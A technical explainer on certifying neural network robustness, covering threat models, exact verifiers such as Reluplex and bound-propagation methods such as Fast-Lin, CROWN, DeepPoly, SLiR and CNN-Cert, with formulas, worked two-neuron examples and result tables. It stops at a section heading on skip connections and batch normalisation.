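# Verifying neural networks of any architecture, and against semantic changes to their inputs

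## What a robustness certificate says, and what early verifiers could not handle

Neural network verification aims to prove how a trained neural network behaves on a whole set of inputs. A neural network is a function built from layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and passes each sum through a nonlinear *activation function*, most often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A classifier computes one score per class and outputs the class with the highest score. Running the network on an input shows the result for that input only, but a verifier has to cover every input in the set, and there are usually infinitely many.

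Much of the interest in such proofs comes from the discovery in 2013 of *adversarial examples*, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network changes its answer. The obvious way to look for this weakness is to attack the network with a search algorithm. A successful attack shows that the network is vulnerable, but a failed one doesn't rule out that a different attack would succeed. By 2018, defences that had passed such tests had a poor record. Wong and Kolter (2017) recall in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* that attackers broke many of the defence papers at one leading conference before the reviewers had finished reading them. A proof covers every attack that stays within the changes it allows for, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

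ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is one system that needs this kind of proof. It takes in the position, heading and speed of an intruding aircraft and issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original design kept its advisories in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, a worrying size for certified avionics hardware, so developers explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that fit in 3 MB. Earlier certification work had run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues argued in *Reluplex* (2017) that simulation is not enough for a network whose inputs vary continuously, because the network may give a faulty advisory between the simulated points. Their verifier, also named Reluplex, proved that one of the networks always advises a strong right turn when an intruder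 is near and approaching from the left. It also found an input on which another network disagreed with the table. A different property failed on 35 networks, but their behaviour turned out to be acceptable and the property too strict.

### The property

That statement begins with a *threat model*: the set of changed inputs against which the network's answer is to hold. The usual choice is an ℓp ball. Around an input $x_0$ it contains every $x$ whose distance from $x_0$, measured in the ℓp norm, is at most ε:

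$$B_p(x_0,\varepsilon)=\{x : \|x-x_0\|_p\le\varepsilon\}$$

For images, the most common choice is the ℓ∞ norm, which lets each pixel change by at most ε, independently of the others. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, ε = 2/255 lets each pixel change by up to two of the 255 steps between black and full intensity. The ℓ2 norm limits the Euclidean length of the change. The ℓ1 norm limits the sum of the absolute pixel changes, so an attacker can concentrate the whole change in a few pixels.

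Let $c$ be the class the network predicts for $x_0$ and $j$ some rival class. The *margin* is the difference between their scores, $g_j(x)=f_c(x)-f_j(x)$. While it stays positive, $j$ cannot overtake $c$. So the property to prove is that the smallest margin, over all rivals and over the entire threat model, is positive:

$$\min_{j\neq c}\ \min_{x\in B_p(x_0,\varepsilon)} g_j(x)>0$$

It is better to bound the margin directly than to bound the two scores separately. The input that minimizes $f_c$ may differ from the one that maximizes $f_j$, so separate bounds can combine the two into a case that no single input produces. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) bounds the margin directly by subtracting row $j$ of the last layer's weights from row $c$, so that the network outputs the margin.

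A certificate of this kind covers one input and one threat model. It guarantees that the network's answer stays the same under the changes that the threat model allows, but the answer may be wrong. To judge a network as a whole, researchers therefore report its *verified error*, the share of test inputs that the network gets wrong or the verifier cannot certify. Wong and Kolter trained a network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, whose verified error was 5.8% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, which means that no attack within that radius can raise the error on those test images above 5.8%.

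### The true minimum, and what lies on either side of it

The *minimum distortion* for an input is the size of the smallest change that alters the network's answer, and it is the largest radius anyone could truthfully certify. A successful attack gives an upper bound on it, because the minimum cannot exceed a change already known to work. A *certified radius* is a lower bound, a size of change up to which the answer provably stays the same. Weng and colleagues measured all three on networks small enough for an exact answer, using their own method, Fast-Lin, to compute the certified radius and Reluplex to find the minimum. The figures are averages over 100 MNIST images, each with a randomly chosen rival class, in the ℓ∞ norm.

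| Network | Certified radius (Fast-Lin) | True minimum (Reluplex) | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 20 neurons each | 0.0309 | 0.0777 | 0.0806 |
| 3 layers, 20 neurons each | 0.0229 | 0.0682 | 0.0811 |
| 2 layers, 1,024 neurons each | 0.0308 | infeasible | 0.1291 |
| 3 layers, 1,024 neurons each | 0.0222 | infeasible | 0.1484 |

On the smallest network, the attack came within 4% of the true minimum while the certificate was 2.5 times too small, so nearly all of the gap between them came from the certificate's loose bound. On the larger networks, the gap grew to a factor of four and then almost seven. The loose bound is probably the main cause there too, but confirming this would require knowing the true minimum.

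Fast-Lin finds its radius by bisection. It picks an ε, computes a lower bound on the margin, and tries a larger ε if the bound is positive and a smaller one if not. A negative bound is inconclusive, because the ball may contain an adversarial example or the bound may be too loose to exclude one.

### Exact answers and what they cost

A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved, and *complete* if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property. Fast-Lin is sound but incomplete. Reluplex is both in theory, but its implementation uses floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that, because of rounding errors, the program is not guaranteed to be sound.

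Complete verification takes a lot of computation because ReLUs are nonlinear. Each ReLU is either active (it passes its input through) or inactive (it outputs zero), and once every ReLU has a fixed state, the network is linear and easy to analyse. But *n* ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. Reluplex is designed to avoid checking them all. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities, by temporarily letting a ReLU's input and output disagree and repairing them later. It splits the problem into an active and an inactive case only after it has repaired the same ReLU five times. Splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to leave the rest with only one possible state.

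Even so, some queries took hours or days. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs. At one input point, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove robustness for a radius of 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, for a radius of 0.1. Checking one of the collision avoidance properties took two days on a single network.

There is a theoretical reason to expect this. Katz and colleagues showed that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, which puts it among a large family of problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case. Their argument turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, 3-SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each offering three alternatives $q_1,q_2,q_3$. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. Then one ReLU is enough to evaluate a clause:

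$$y = 1-\max(0,\ 1-q_1-q_2-q_3)$$

This equals 1 if at least one alternative holds and 0 if none does. The sum of the results for all *n* clauses equals *n* exactly when the choice solves the puzzle. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach *n* would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. The original proof had flaws, including in its treatment of inputs between 0 and 1. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repairs them and extends the hardness result to networks with a single layer.

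Finding an approximate answer is also hard. Weng and colleagues proved that, for ℓ1 changes, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a radius within a factor of 0.99 ln *n* of the true minimum for a network of *n* neurons, unless P = NP. A fast verifier may still do well in practice.

Exact verification has improved much since Reluplex. In the field's 2026 annual competition, three tools each settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries with a limit of 116 seconds per query (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). Larger networks can still take too long to verify. On one image classifier trained to be easy to certify, the competition's winning tool left 14.33% of 10,000 queries undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

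### Bounds in place of exact answers

A faster alternative is to compute a range that certainly contains the network's output but may be too wide. The simplest way to do this is *interval bound propagation*, which starts from the lowest and highest value of each input and computes bounds on each neuron, layer by layer, up to the scores. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice, but it ignores how neurons depend on one another. For example, if an input $x$ lies between −1 and 1, the neurons ReLU($x$) and ReLU($-x$) each range from 0 to 1. If the next layer adds their outputs, interval arithmetic puts the sum between 0 and 2. But the two are never positive together, so the sum never exceeds 1. In a deep network, such errors carry over from one layer to the next and can build up.

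*Linear relaxation* keeps track of the dependence by bounding each ReLU between two linear functions of its input. The graph of the ReLU is flat up to zero and then slopes upward. If the input can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, the upper bound is the straight line joining the ends of the graph over that range, and the lower bound is the parallel line that touches the graph at the bend. In the example above, the upper bounds for the two neurons are (*x* + 1)/2 and (−*x* + 1)/2. When they are added, the *x* cancels and leaves 1, the correct maximum. Interval arithmetic misses this cancellation because it keeps only the range of each neuron's output, not how the output depends on *x*.

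Fast-Lin uses this band. It replaces each undecided ReLU with one edge or the other, depending on the sign of the weight that follows, until the network's score lies between two linear functions of the input. A short formula then gives their extreme values over an ℓp ball. The band for each neuron depends on the range of values that can enter it (its *pre-activation bounds*), so the method first has to bound the earlier layers in the same way. *Fast Training of Provably Robust Neural Networks by SingleProp* (2021) explains that the result is usually tighter than interval propagation because the method carries linear functions through the network and converts them to numbers only at the end of each pass.

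Wong and Kolter arrived at nearly the same computation from optimisation theory. They enclose the scores that the network can reach under the threat model in a larger convex region, and find the smallest margin in that region. If this margin is positive, the property holds. Finding it means solving a linear program, which is far too slow to do for every image and every rival class. But every linear program has a *dual*, a companion problem in which any admissible solution, even a poor one, gives a valid lower bound on the original. Wong and Kolter showed that one backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network produces such a solution. With their default choice of dual solution, the layer-by-layer bounds are the same as Fast-Lin's.

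Weng and colleagues report that Fast-Lin and a companion method ran more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex on small networks, and handled networks with over 10,000 neurons within tens of seconds on one processor core. The two methods' certified radii usually differed by about 10% from those of methods that solve linear programs, and never by more than 35%.

### Three restrictions in early 2018

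These fast methods worked for a narrow class of problems. One limit was that they needed ReLUs, because the sloping band relies on a graph made of two straight pieces. Functions such as tanh and the sigmoid, which are common in recurrent networks, have curved graphs. In *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), Zhang, Weng and colleagues removed this restriction with CROWN, which chooses suitable lines for each neuron and each activation function.

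Early verifiers were also suited mostly to *fully connected* layers, in which every neuron receives every output of the layer before. Wong and Kolter's procedure already accepted convolutions, the sliding filters of image networks, because a convolution is a linear operation, and their MNIST network was convolutional. Other verifiers commonly rewrote a convolution as a very large fully connected layer, which gives correct bounds but wastes a lot of computation. *CNN-Cert* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2018) used the structure of convolutions directly and added support for pooling, batch normalisation and skip connections.

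These advances cannot each be credited to a single method. In May 2018, *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, by Wong, Metzen and colleagues, had already extended the dual approach to skip connections and general nonlinearities, and had lowered the verified error on MNIST from 5.8% to 3.1%. Later, the software library auto_LiRPA derived bounds automatically for any computational graph, so a new architecture no longer needed a new derivation by hand.

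The remaining restriction was the threat model. Fast-Lin and the dual method certified norm balls, and many ordinary changes to an image do not fit into a small one. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees or shifting its hue can change almost every pixel by a large amount without obscuring the content. Enlarging the ball does not help, because on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around any image contains a blank grey square, and no useful classifier gives the same answer for everything in that ball. Semantify-NN instead described the change with a few parameters, such as an angle or a hue shift, and placed extra layers in front of the network to compute the altered image from them.

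## Bounding activation functions other than ReLU

Fast-Lin encloses each ReLU between two parallel lines. CROWN works with any activation function and any two lines, parallel or not, as long as one stays below the function and the other above it over the range of values that can enter the neuron. For an activation function σ whose input $y$ lies between $l$ and $u$, Zhang and colleagues require

$$\alpha_L(y+\beta_L)\ \le\ \sigma(y)\ \le\ \alpha_U(y+\beta_U)\qquad\text{for } l\le y\le u$$

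The numbers $\alpha_L$ and $\alpha_U$ are the slopes, and $\beta_L$ and $\beta_U$ shift the lines sideways. Every neuron can have its own pair of lines. Fast-Lin is the special case in which σ is the ReLU and the two slopes are equal.

### From two lines per neuron to a bound on the output

Suppose the network has $m$ layers. Layer $k$ multiplies the activations it receives by a weight matrix $W^{(k)}$, adds a bias vector $b^{(k)}$ and, except in the last layer, applies σ. Suppose also that we already know the range from $l$ to $u$ for every hidden neuron, so each neuron has its two lines.

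To find a lower bound on an output, CROWN starts at the last layer, where the output is a weighted sum of the activations before it. It replaces each activation with its lower line if the activation's weight is positive and with its upper line if the weight is negative, so no replacement can increase the output. This gives a lower bound that is linear in the inputs to the last hidden layer's activation functions. Those inputs are weighted sums of the activations one layer earlier, so CROWN repeats the step, layer by layer, until the bound depends only on the network's input $x$.

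In symbols, let the row vector $\Omega^{(k)}$ hold the coefficients at layer $k$. For output $j$, it starts as $e_j^\top$, which has a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. Each step backward is then

$$\Omega^{(k-1)}=\left(\Omega^{(k)}W^{(k)}\right)\odot\omega^{(k-1)}$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The vector $\omega^{(k-1)}$ contains the chosen slopes: $\alpha_L$ where the entry of $\Omega^{(k)}W^{(k)}$ is zero or positive, and $\alpha_U$ where it is negative. At the input layer there is no activation function to replace, so every entry of $\omega^{(0)}$ is 1. If $\theta^{(k)}$ collects the matching shifts $\beta$, with zeros for the output layer, the result is

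$$f_j(x)\ \ge\ \Omega^{(0)}x+\sum_{k=1}^{m}\Omega^{(k)}\left(b^{(k)}+\theta^{(k)}\right)$$

The same method gives an upper bound if the two lines are exchanged. CROWN can also bound a margin instead of a single score by subtracting last-layer rows, as Fast-Lin does.

The right-hand side still depends on $x$, and the verifier needs its smallest value over the whole threat model. Only the term $\Omega^{(0)}x$ varies. Over an ℓp ball of radius ε around $x_0$, its minimum has a closed form:

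$$\min_{\|x-x_0\|_p\le\varepsilon}\Omega^{(0)}x\ =\ \Omega^{(0)}x_0-\varepsilon\,\|\Omega^{(0)}\|_q,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

The ℓq norm is the *dual norm* of the ℓp norm, and it measures how much an attacker can change a linear function with a given budget. Take two pixels with coefficients 3 and −4 and a radius of 0.1. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker can move both pixels by 0.1, each in the harmful direction, and lower the sum by 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7. Under the ℓ1 norm, the best attack spends the whole budget on the pixel with the larger coefficient and achieves 0.4. Under the ℓ2 norm, the answer is 0.1 times the Euclidean length of the coefficient vector, or 0.5. Putting the minimum into the earlier inequality gives CROWN's bound on the output:

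$$\gamma_j^L=\Omega^{(0)}x_0-\varepsilon\,\|\Omega^{(0)}\|_q+\sum_{k=1}^{m}\Omega^{(k)}\left(b^{(k)}+\theta^{(k)}\right)$$

The pre-activation bounds come from the same formula. The inputs to the first hidden layer are linear in $x$, so the dual norm gives their ranges exactly. CROWN uses those ranges to choose the bounding lines for the first layer's activations, then treats each neuron of the second layer as the output of a shorter network. It repeats this for each later layer, with a new backward pass each time. For $m$ layers of $n$ neurons, a backward pass for one layer takes $O(mn^3)$ time because it multiplies a chain of $n\times n$ matrices, so all the passes together take $O(m^2n^3)$.

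CROWN searches for the largest radius with a positive margin by bisection, as Fast-Lin does, and recomputes everything from the first layer for each radius it tries. It cannot solve for this radius directly, even though ε appears only once in the formula, because a larger ε also widens the range of every neuron, which changes the lines and hence all the coefficients.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe the same backward pass as the core of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2025. They compare it to backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients when training a network. Both go backward through the network one operation at a time and take about as long.

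### Lines for S-shaped functions

Zhang and colleagues worked out the bounding lines for tanh, the sigmoid and arctan, which are all S-shaped. All three functions are convex (curve upward) to the left of zero and concave (curve downward) to the right, so the same rules work for each. The rules use the *chord*, the straight line joining the two ends of the graph over the neuron's range, and tangents, which touch the curve at one point.

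| Range of the neuron's input | Line below | Line above |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely positive | Chord | Tangent at any point in the range |
| Entirely negative | Tangent at any point in the range | Chord |
| Contains zero | Line through the right end of the graph that touches the curve left of zero | Line through the left end of the graph that touches the curve right of zero |

When the range contains zero, the chord can cross the curve. For tanh on the range from −1 to 2, the chord rises from −0.762 to 0.964, with a slope of about 0.575. At zero the chord is at −0.186 but tanh is 0, so the chord is not an upper bound. It isn't a lower bound either, because tanh is below it between −1 and about −0.56.

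CROWN instead draws the upper line through the left end, the point (−1, −0.762), and looks for the point $d\ge 0$ where such a line just touches the curve. At that point the slope of the line has to equal the slope of tanh:

$$\frac{\tanh(d)-\tanh(-1)}{d+1}=1-\tanh^2(d)$$

This equation has no simple solution, but a binary search finds $d\approx 0.458$, which gives the upper line a slope of about 0.816. The lower line goes through the right end, (2, 0.964), and touches the curve at about −0.770, with a slope of about 0.582. Fast-Lin could not have used this pair because it requires the two lines to be parallel.

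Sometimes the touching point falls outside the neuron's input range. If the range in this example were −0.5 to 2, the lower line would touch the curve at −0.770. In that case the chord stays below the curve over the whole range, so CROWN uses it as the lower line instead.

### Two neurons worked in full

CROWN also bounds the ReLU more flexibly than Fast-Lin. When a ReLU's input range $[l,u]$ includes both negative and positive values, the upper line still joins the ends of the graph, but the lower line can be any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues set this slope to 1 if $u\ge |l|$ and to 0 otherwise. This adaptive rule minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU.

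A small network shows what the lines gain and where the rule can go wrong. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie between −1 and 1, and let

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$$

Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) use these two neurons in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* to explain DeepPoly, a closely related verifier that they developed in parallel with CROWN.

The threat model is an ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 around (0, 0). The dual norm of the coefficients is 2 for both neurons, so each input ranges from −2 to 2. The upper line for each ReLU joins the points (−2, 0) and (2, 2), which makes it $y/2+1$. Both ReLUs have a weight of 1 in the sum, so the upper bound uses the upper line for both:

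$$f\ \le\ \frac{x_1+x_2}{2}+1+\frac{x_1-x_2}{2}+1\ =\ x_1+2\ \le\ 3$$

Interval arithmetic gives 4 because it lets both ReLUs reach 2 at once. CROWN gives a tighter bound because $x_2$ cancels. The true maximum is 2, which the network reaches at $x_1=1$ for every value of $x_2$. The remaining error comes from the upper lines. At the corner (1, 1), for example, the second ReLU receives 0 and outputs 0, but its upper line gives 1.

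For the lower bound, suppose both lower lines have slope $a$. Then

$$f\ \ge\ a(x_1+x_2)+a(x_1-x_2)\ =\ 2a\,x_1\ \ge\ -2a$$

Here $u=|l|=2$, so the adaptive rule picks slope 1 and the bound is −2. Fast-Lin's parallel lines have slope ½ and give a bound of −1. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) uses the same parallel lines on these neurons to illustrate DeepZ, another early verifier. Slope 0 and interval arithmetic both give the true minimum, 0.

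| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0 | 4 |
| Parallel lines (Fast-Lin, DeepZ) | −1 | 3 |
| CROWN, adaptive rule | −2 | 3 |
| DeepPoly | 0 | 3 |
| True range | 0 | 2 |

DeepPoly uses the same smallest-area rule but picks slope 0 when two slopes tie, as they do here, so its better result on this network is luck. Adding 0.1 to the input of each ReLU breaks the tie. The inputs then range from −1.9 to 2.1, and slope 1 leaves the smaller area, so both methods use it. They get a lower bound of −1.8, while slope 0 would still give the true minimum of 0.

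Choosing the lines with the smallest area at each neuron therefore may not give the best bound on the output. The area weights all inputs in a neuron's range equally, but the output bound depends on the lines' values at one worst-case input. In the example, that input has $x_1=-1$, where the inputs to the two ReLUs add up to −2, so a lower line with slope 1 is well below the ReLU. To limit the loss of precision, a verifier can also compute interval bounds and keep the better of the two results, since both are valid. Later verifiers tune the slopes to improve the output bound directly.

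Zhang and colleagues also tried bounding the activation functions with parabolas. On the range from −2 to 2, for instance, the parabola $y^2/4+y/2$ stays below the ReLU and meets it at −2, 0 and 2. Using it for both neurons gives

$$f\ \ge\ \frac{x_1^2+x_2^2}{2}+x_1\ \ge\ -\frac12$$

which is better than either −1 or −2. The difficulty is that a sum of parabolas, some with positive and some with negative weights, can have many local minima, so a search may miss the lowest one. The quadratic variant avoids this by using a parabola only where it keeps the problem convex and a straight line everywhere else. It no longer has a closed-form answer, so it finds the minimum by gradient descent. In a network with two layers, it can optimise directly over the input. In deeper networks, it stops at an earlier hidden layer and uses the ranges of the activations there, which loses the link between those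 activations and the input.

### DeepPoly and the choice of lines

DeepPoly comes from *abstract interpretation*, a technique for analysing computer programs by running them on sets of values instead of single values. For each neuron, it stores a range, plus a lower and an upper linear constraint written in terms of earlier neurons. To bound a neuron, it substitutes the constraints backward until only the inputs remain. This is the same computation as CROWN's backward pass. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) calls the two methods "mathematically identical". This is true for ReLU networks, except in how the two methods handle ties.

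Singh and colleagues explain that they keep only one lower line for each ReLU, although $0$ and $y$ are both valid lower bounds and together describe the function more tightly, because keeping both could produce up to $2^p$ lower bounds after substitution for a neuron that adds up $p$ such ReLUs, instead of one. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes Fast-Lin, DeepZ, CROWN and DeepPoly as versions of a single scheme with one line above the function and one below. Of these, only Fast-Lin and DeepZ force the lines to be parallel. Keeping both lower lines would not have improved the upper bound in the two-neuron example, since the upper lines alone allow a value of 3.

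Singh and colleagues also designed DeepPoly to be sound in floating-point arithmetic, a guarantee that Fast-Lin, like Reluplex, lacks.

DeepPoly and CROWN bound S-shaped functions differently. When the range contains zero, DeepPoly takes the slope of the curve at each end of the range and draws two parallel lines with the smaller slope, the lower line through the left end of the graph and the upper line through the right end. Unlike CROWN, it doesn't search for a touching point. For tanh between −1 and 2, the slope is only 0.071, and the band between the lines has about four times the area of CROWN's.

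But DeepPoly's lines are tighter at the ends of the range. Its upper line peaks at 0.964, the true maximum of tanh on this range, while CROWN's reaches 1.687 at the right end. If the worst case for the output occurs there, CROWN's line gives the worse bound even though it encloses less area.

The choice of bounding lines can decide whether a proof succeeds. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two sigmoid neurons, each with inputs between −2 and 2, in which the network is robust if its output is always positive. The lines that enclose the smallest area bound the output between −0.079 and 6.073, so the proof fails. Tangents at the two ends of the range enclose about six times as much area, but they bound the output between 0.177 and 5.817, so the proof succeeds. On this symmetric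 range, DeepPoly would use the same tangents.

The same paper compares three tools that choose lines for S-shaped functions in different ways, on 20 networks. VeriNet certified the largest average radius on 13 of them and DeepCert on the other seven, and the two differed by less than 3%. RobustVerifier certified the smallest on all 20, in one case by 22%. So a poor rule for choosing lines can make the certified radius substantially smaller.

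Zhang, Wu and colleagues propose choosing bounding lines that keep the range of each neuron's output as narrow as possible. They prove this choice is best when none of the network's weights are negative. The proof doesn't extend to ordinary networks, which have weights of both signs. Finding the best lines for those networks is a non-convex optimisation problem over all the neurons together.

### What CROWN certified

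Zhang and colleagues tested CROWN on fully connected networks for MNIST and for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For the ReLU networks, they used the same 100 test images and randomly chosen rival classes as in the Fast-Lin experiments, and left out images that the network misclassified. Each method ran on one processor core. The table gives average certified radii.

| Network | Norm | Fast-Lin | CROWN | Gain |
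|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | ℓ1 | 1.576 | 1.882 | 19% |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | ℓ2 | 0.189 | 0.228 | 21% |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | ℓ∞ | 0.00823 | 0.00997 | 21% |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | ℓ1 | 0.865 | 1.091 | 26% |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | ℓ2 | 0.0594 | 0.0750 | 26% |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | ℓ∞ | 0.00134 | 0.00169 | 26% |

All of these gains come from choosing the lower line adaptively, since Fast-Lin and CROWN use the same upper line for a ReLU. The smallest-area rule can fail on a particular network, but it helped on average, and more so in deeper networks. On MNIST, the gain in the ℓ2 norm was 8% with two layers, 16% with three and 21% with four. CROWN took about 3.6 seconds per image on the MNIST network and 17 to 22 seconds on the CIFAR-10 network, roughly twice as long as Fast-Lin.

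The certified radii are small. On MNIST, an ℓ∞ radius of 0.00997 allows each pixel to change by about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps. On CIFAR-10, the radius of 0.00169 is less than half a step. Ordinary image files store brightness in whole steps, so the only stored image within that radius is the original. The best attacks needed a change of 0.1303 on the MNIST network and 0.0218 on the CIFAR-10 network, both about 13 times the certified radius. Gains of 21% and 26% are modest compared with that gap.

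For tanh, sigmoid and arctan, Zhang and colleagues did not compare CROWN with any other method. They trained new networks to about the same accuracy as the ReLU networks and certified these average ℓ∞ radii:

| Network | ReLU | tanh | sigmoid | arctan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 | 0.0258 | 0.0118 | 0.0212 | 0.0136 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers of 2,048 | 0.00114 | 0.00055 | – | 0.00055 |

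The sigmoid entry for CIFAR-10 is missing because those networks were much less accurate. The paper's appendix attributes the same MNIST figures for tanh, sigmoid and arctan to networks with four layers, but the running times suggest that three is correct.

A smaller certified radius can mean that the network is easier to fool or that the lines fit its activation function less well, so these figures do not show that tanh networks are less robust than ReLU networks. Attack results would help to tell the two explanations apart, but the paper reports them only for the ReLU networks.

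The paper reports about 20% extra time for curved functions. This matches its CIFAR-10 measurements, which range from 16% to 25%. On MNIST the overhead was 28% to 40%, though this was only about half a second per image.

### GELU, Swish and other newer functions

CROWN can handle any activation function, but someone still has to work out the bounding lines for each one. This has become harder as networks have adopted new functions. GELU, used in the language models GPT and BERT, multiplies its input $x$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. Swish multiplies $x$ by the sigmoid of $x$. As $x$ increases, both functions dip below zero before rising, so the rules for S-shaped functions do not apply.

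Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, replace the separate rules with a general one, which they call SLiR. It picks a slope $m$ first and then moves the line up until it clears the function σ everywhere in the range. The height it needs is

$$b(m)=\max_{l\le y\le u}\big(\sigma(y)-my\big)$$

and the minimum of the same expression gives a lower line. The largest and smallest values can occur only at the ends of the range or where the slope of σ equals $m$, so for many functions SLiR has to check just a few points. For tanh between −1 and 2 with $m=0.6$, the candidates are −1, 2 and the two points ±0.746 where tanh has a slope of 0.6. The largest value is 0.185 and the smallest is −0.236, so $0.6y+0.185$ lies above tanh and $0.6y-0.236$ lies below it.

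For GELU, Swish and similar functions, no simple formula gives the points where the function has a chosen slope, so SLiR encloses the function between two chains of short straight segments and shifts its lines until they touch these chains. It needs only a limit on how steep the function can be to guarantee that the segments enclose it. SLiR builds the chains once and reuses them for every slope it tries, which saves computation when a verifier tunes the slopes over many rounds.

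Kern and colleagues compared SLiR with α-CROWN, the version of CROWN that tunes its slopes, on convolutional networks for MNIST. Each pixel could change by up to 8/255. The table shows how many of 100 images each method certified. The second column gives the number of images for which an attack found no adversarial example, which is the most any sound verifier could certify.

| Activation | Attack failed | α-CROWN, before tuning | α-CROWN, after tuning | SLiR, before tuning | SLiR, after tuning |
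|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 92 | 64 | 70 | 72 | 75 |
| Swish | 86 | 34 | 47 | 76 | 76 |
| Mish | 92 | 0 | 6 | 63 | 66 |
| LiSHT | 95 | 0 | 9 | 81 | 86 |

α-CROWN has lines designed for GELU, and there the difference is small. It has none for Mish, which is $x\tanh(\ln(1+e^x))$, so it breaks the function into an exponential, a logarithm, a tanh and a product, and bounds each of them separately. The errors add up, and the bounds become almost useless. SLiR bounds the whole function at once. For tanh and the sigmoid, whose lines researchers have refined since 2018, the advantage nearly disappears: after tuning, SLiR certified 21 images on a tanh network to α-CROWN's 20, and both certified 33 on a sigmoid network.

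SLiR is slower than α-CROWN before any tuning. It took 647 seconds for the GELU network's images, while α-CROWN took 6.7 seconds. SLiR also had much less success on CIFAR-10. Even with a limit of 1/255 per pixel, it certified at most 28 of 100 images on any of the six networks. It certified none on the LiSHT network, although the attack had failed on 56.

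## Convolutions, pooling, batch normalisation and skip connections

CROWN's backward pass can handle a convolutional layer rewritten as a fully connected one, but the resulting weight matrix is almost entirely zeros, so a verifier that multiplies it in full wastes most of its computation. One of the small networks that Boopathy and colleagues used to test CNN-Cert begins with five 3 × 3 filters, which slide over a 28 × 28 MNIST digit and produce 3,380 outputs. Each output depends on nine pixels, and the filters have 45 weights in total. The equivalent matrix has about 2.65 million entries, of which 99% are zero.

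### Bounds in convolutional form

CNN-Cert runs the same backward pass without building the matrix. It treats a layer of activation functions and the convolution after it as one block:

$$z^{(t)}=W^{(t)}*\sigma(z^{(t-1)})+b^{(t)}$$

The symbol ∗ stands for convolution. As in CROWN, the sign of each filter weight decides whether the upper or the lower line replaces the activation. In the upper bound on the output at position $p$, the coefficient of the neuron at offset $i$ in the filter window is then

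$$A_{p,i}=W_i^{+}\,\alpha_{U,\,p+i}+W_i^{-}\,\alpha_{L,\,p+i}$$

Here $W^+$ keeps the positive filter weights and sets the others to zero, and $W^-$ does the same for the negative weights. The formula leaves out the channel numbers. The constant term combines the biases and the shifts of the lines in the same way.

Unlike the weights of a normal filter, these coefficients vary with position, because every neuron has its own pair of lines. They still cover only a 3 × 3 window. Each step backward convolves them with the previous layer's filter, which widens the window to 5 × 5, then 7 × 7, and so on. CNN-Cert stores and multiplies only the numbers inside the window.

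Boopathy and colleagues give a running time of $O(r^2m^6k^4n^3)$ for an input of $r\times r$ pixels and $m$ layers, each with $n$ filters of size $k\times k$ that move one pixel at a time. The fully connected version has about $r^2n$ neurons per layer, so it takes $O(r^6m^2n^3)$. The ratio of the first running time to the second is $(mk/r)^4$, so CNN-Cert should be faster when $mk<r$, that is, when the number of layers times the filter width is smaller than the image width. For 3 × 3 filters on MNIST, this means up to nine layers. In deeper networks, the window grows until it covers most of the image, leaving few zeros to skip. The formulas ignore constant factors, so the actual crossover can be elsewhere.

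The measured times follow this pattern. CNN-Cert was up to 17 times faster than the original Fast-Lin on a three-layer network, but only about three to five times faster on most runs with eight layers. Boopathy and colleagues also wrote a version of Fast-Lin with sparse matrices, which skip the zeros. CNN-Cert was about 25 times faster than this version with two layers and 1.2 times faster with eight, but it ran at only 0.6 times the speed on an eight-layer network with 20 filters per layer. The complexity formulas don't explain that last result, since both grow with $n^3$, so it probably reflects how efficiently each program was written.

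### Skip connections and batch normalisation

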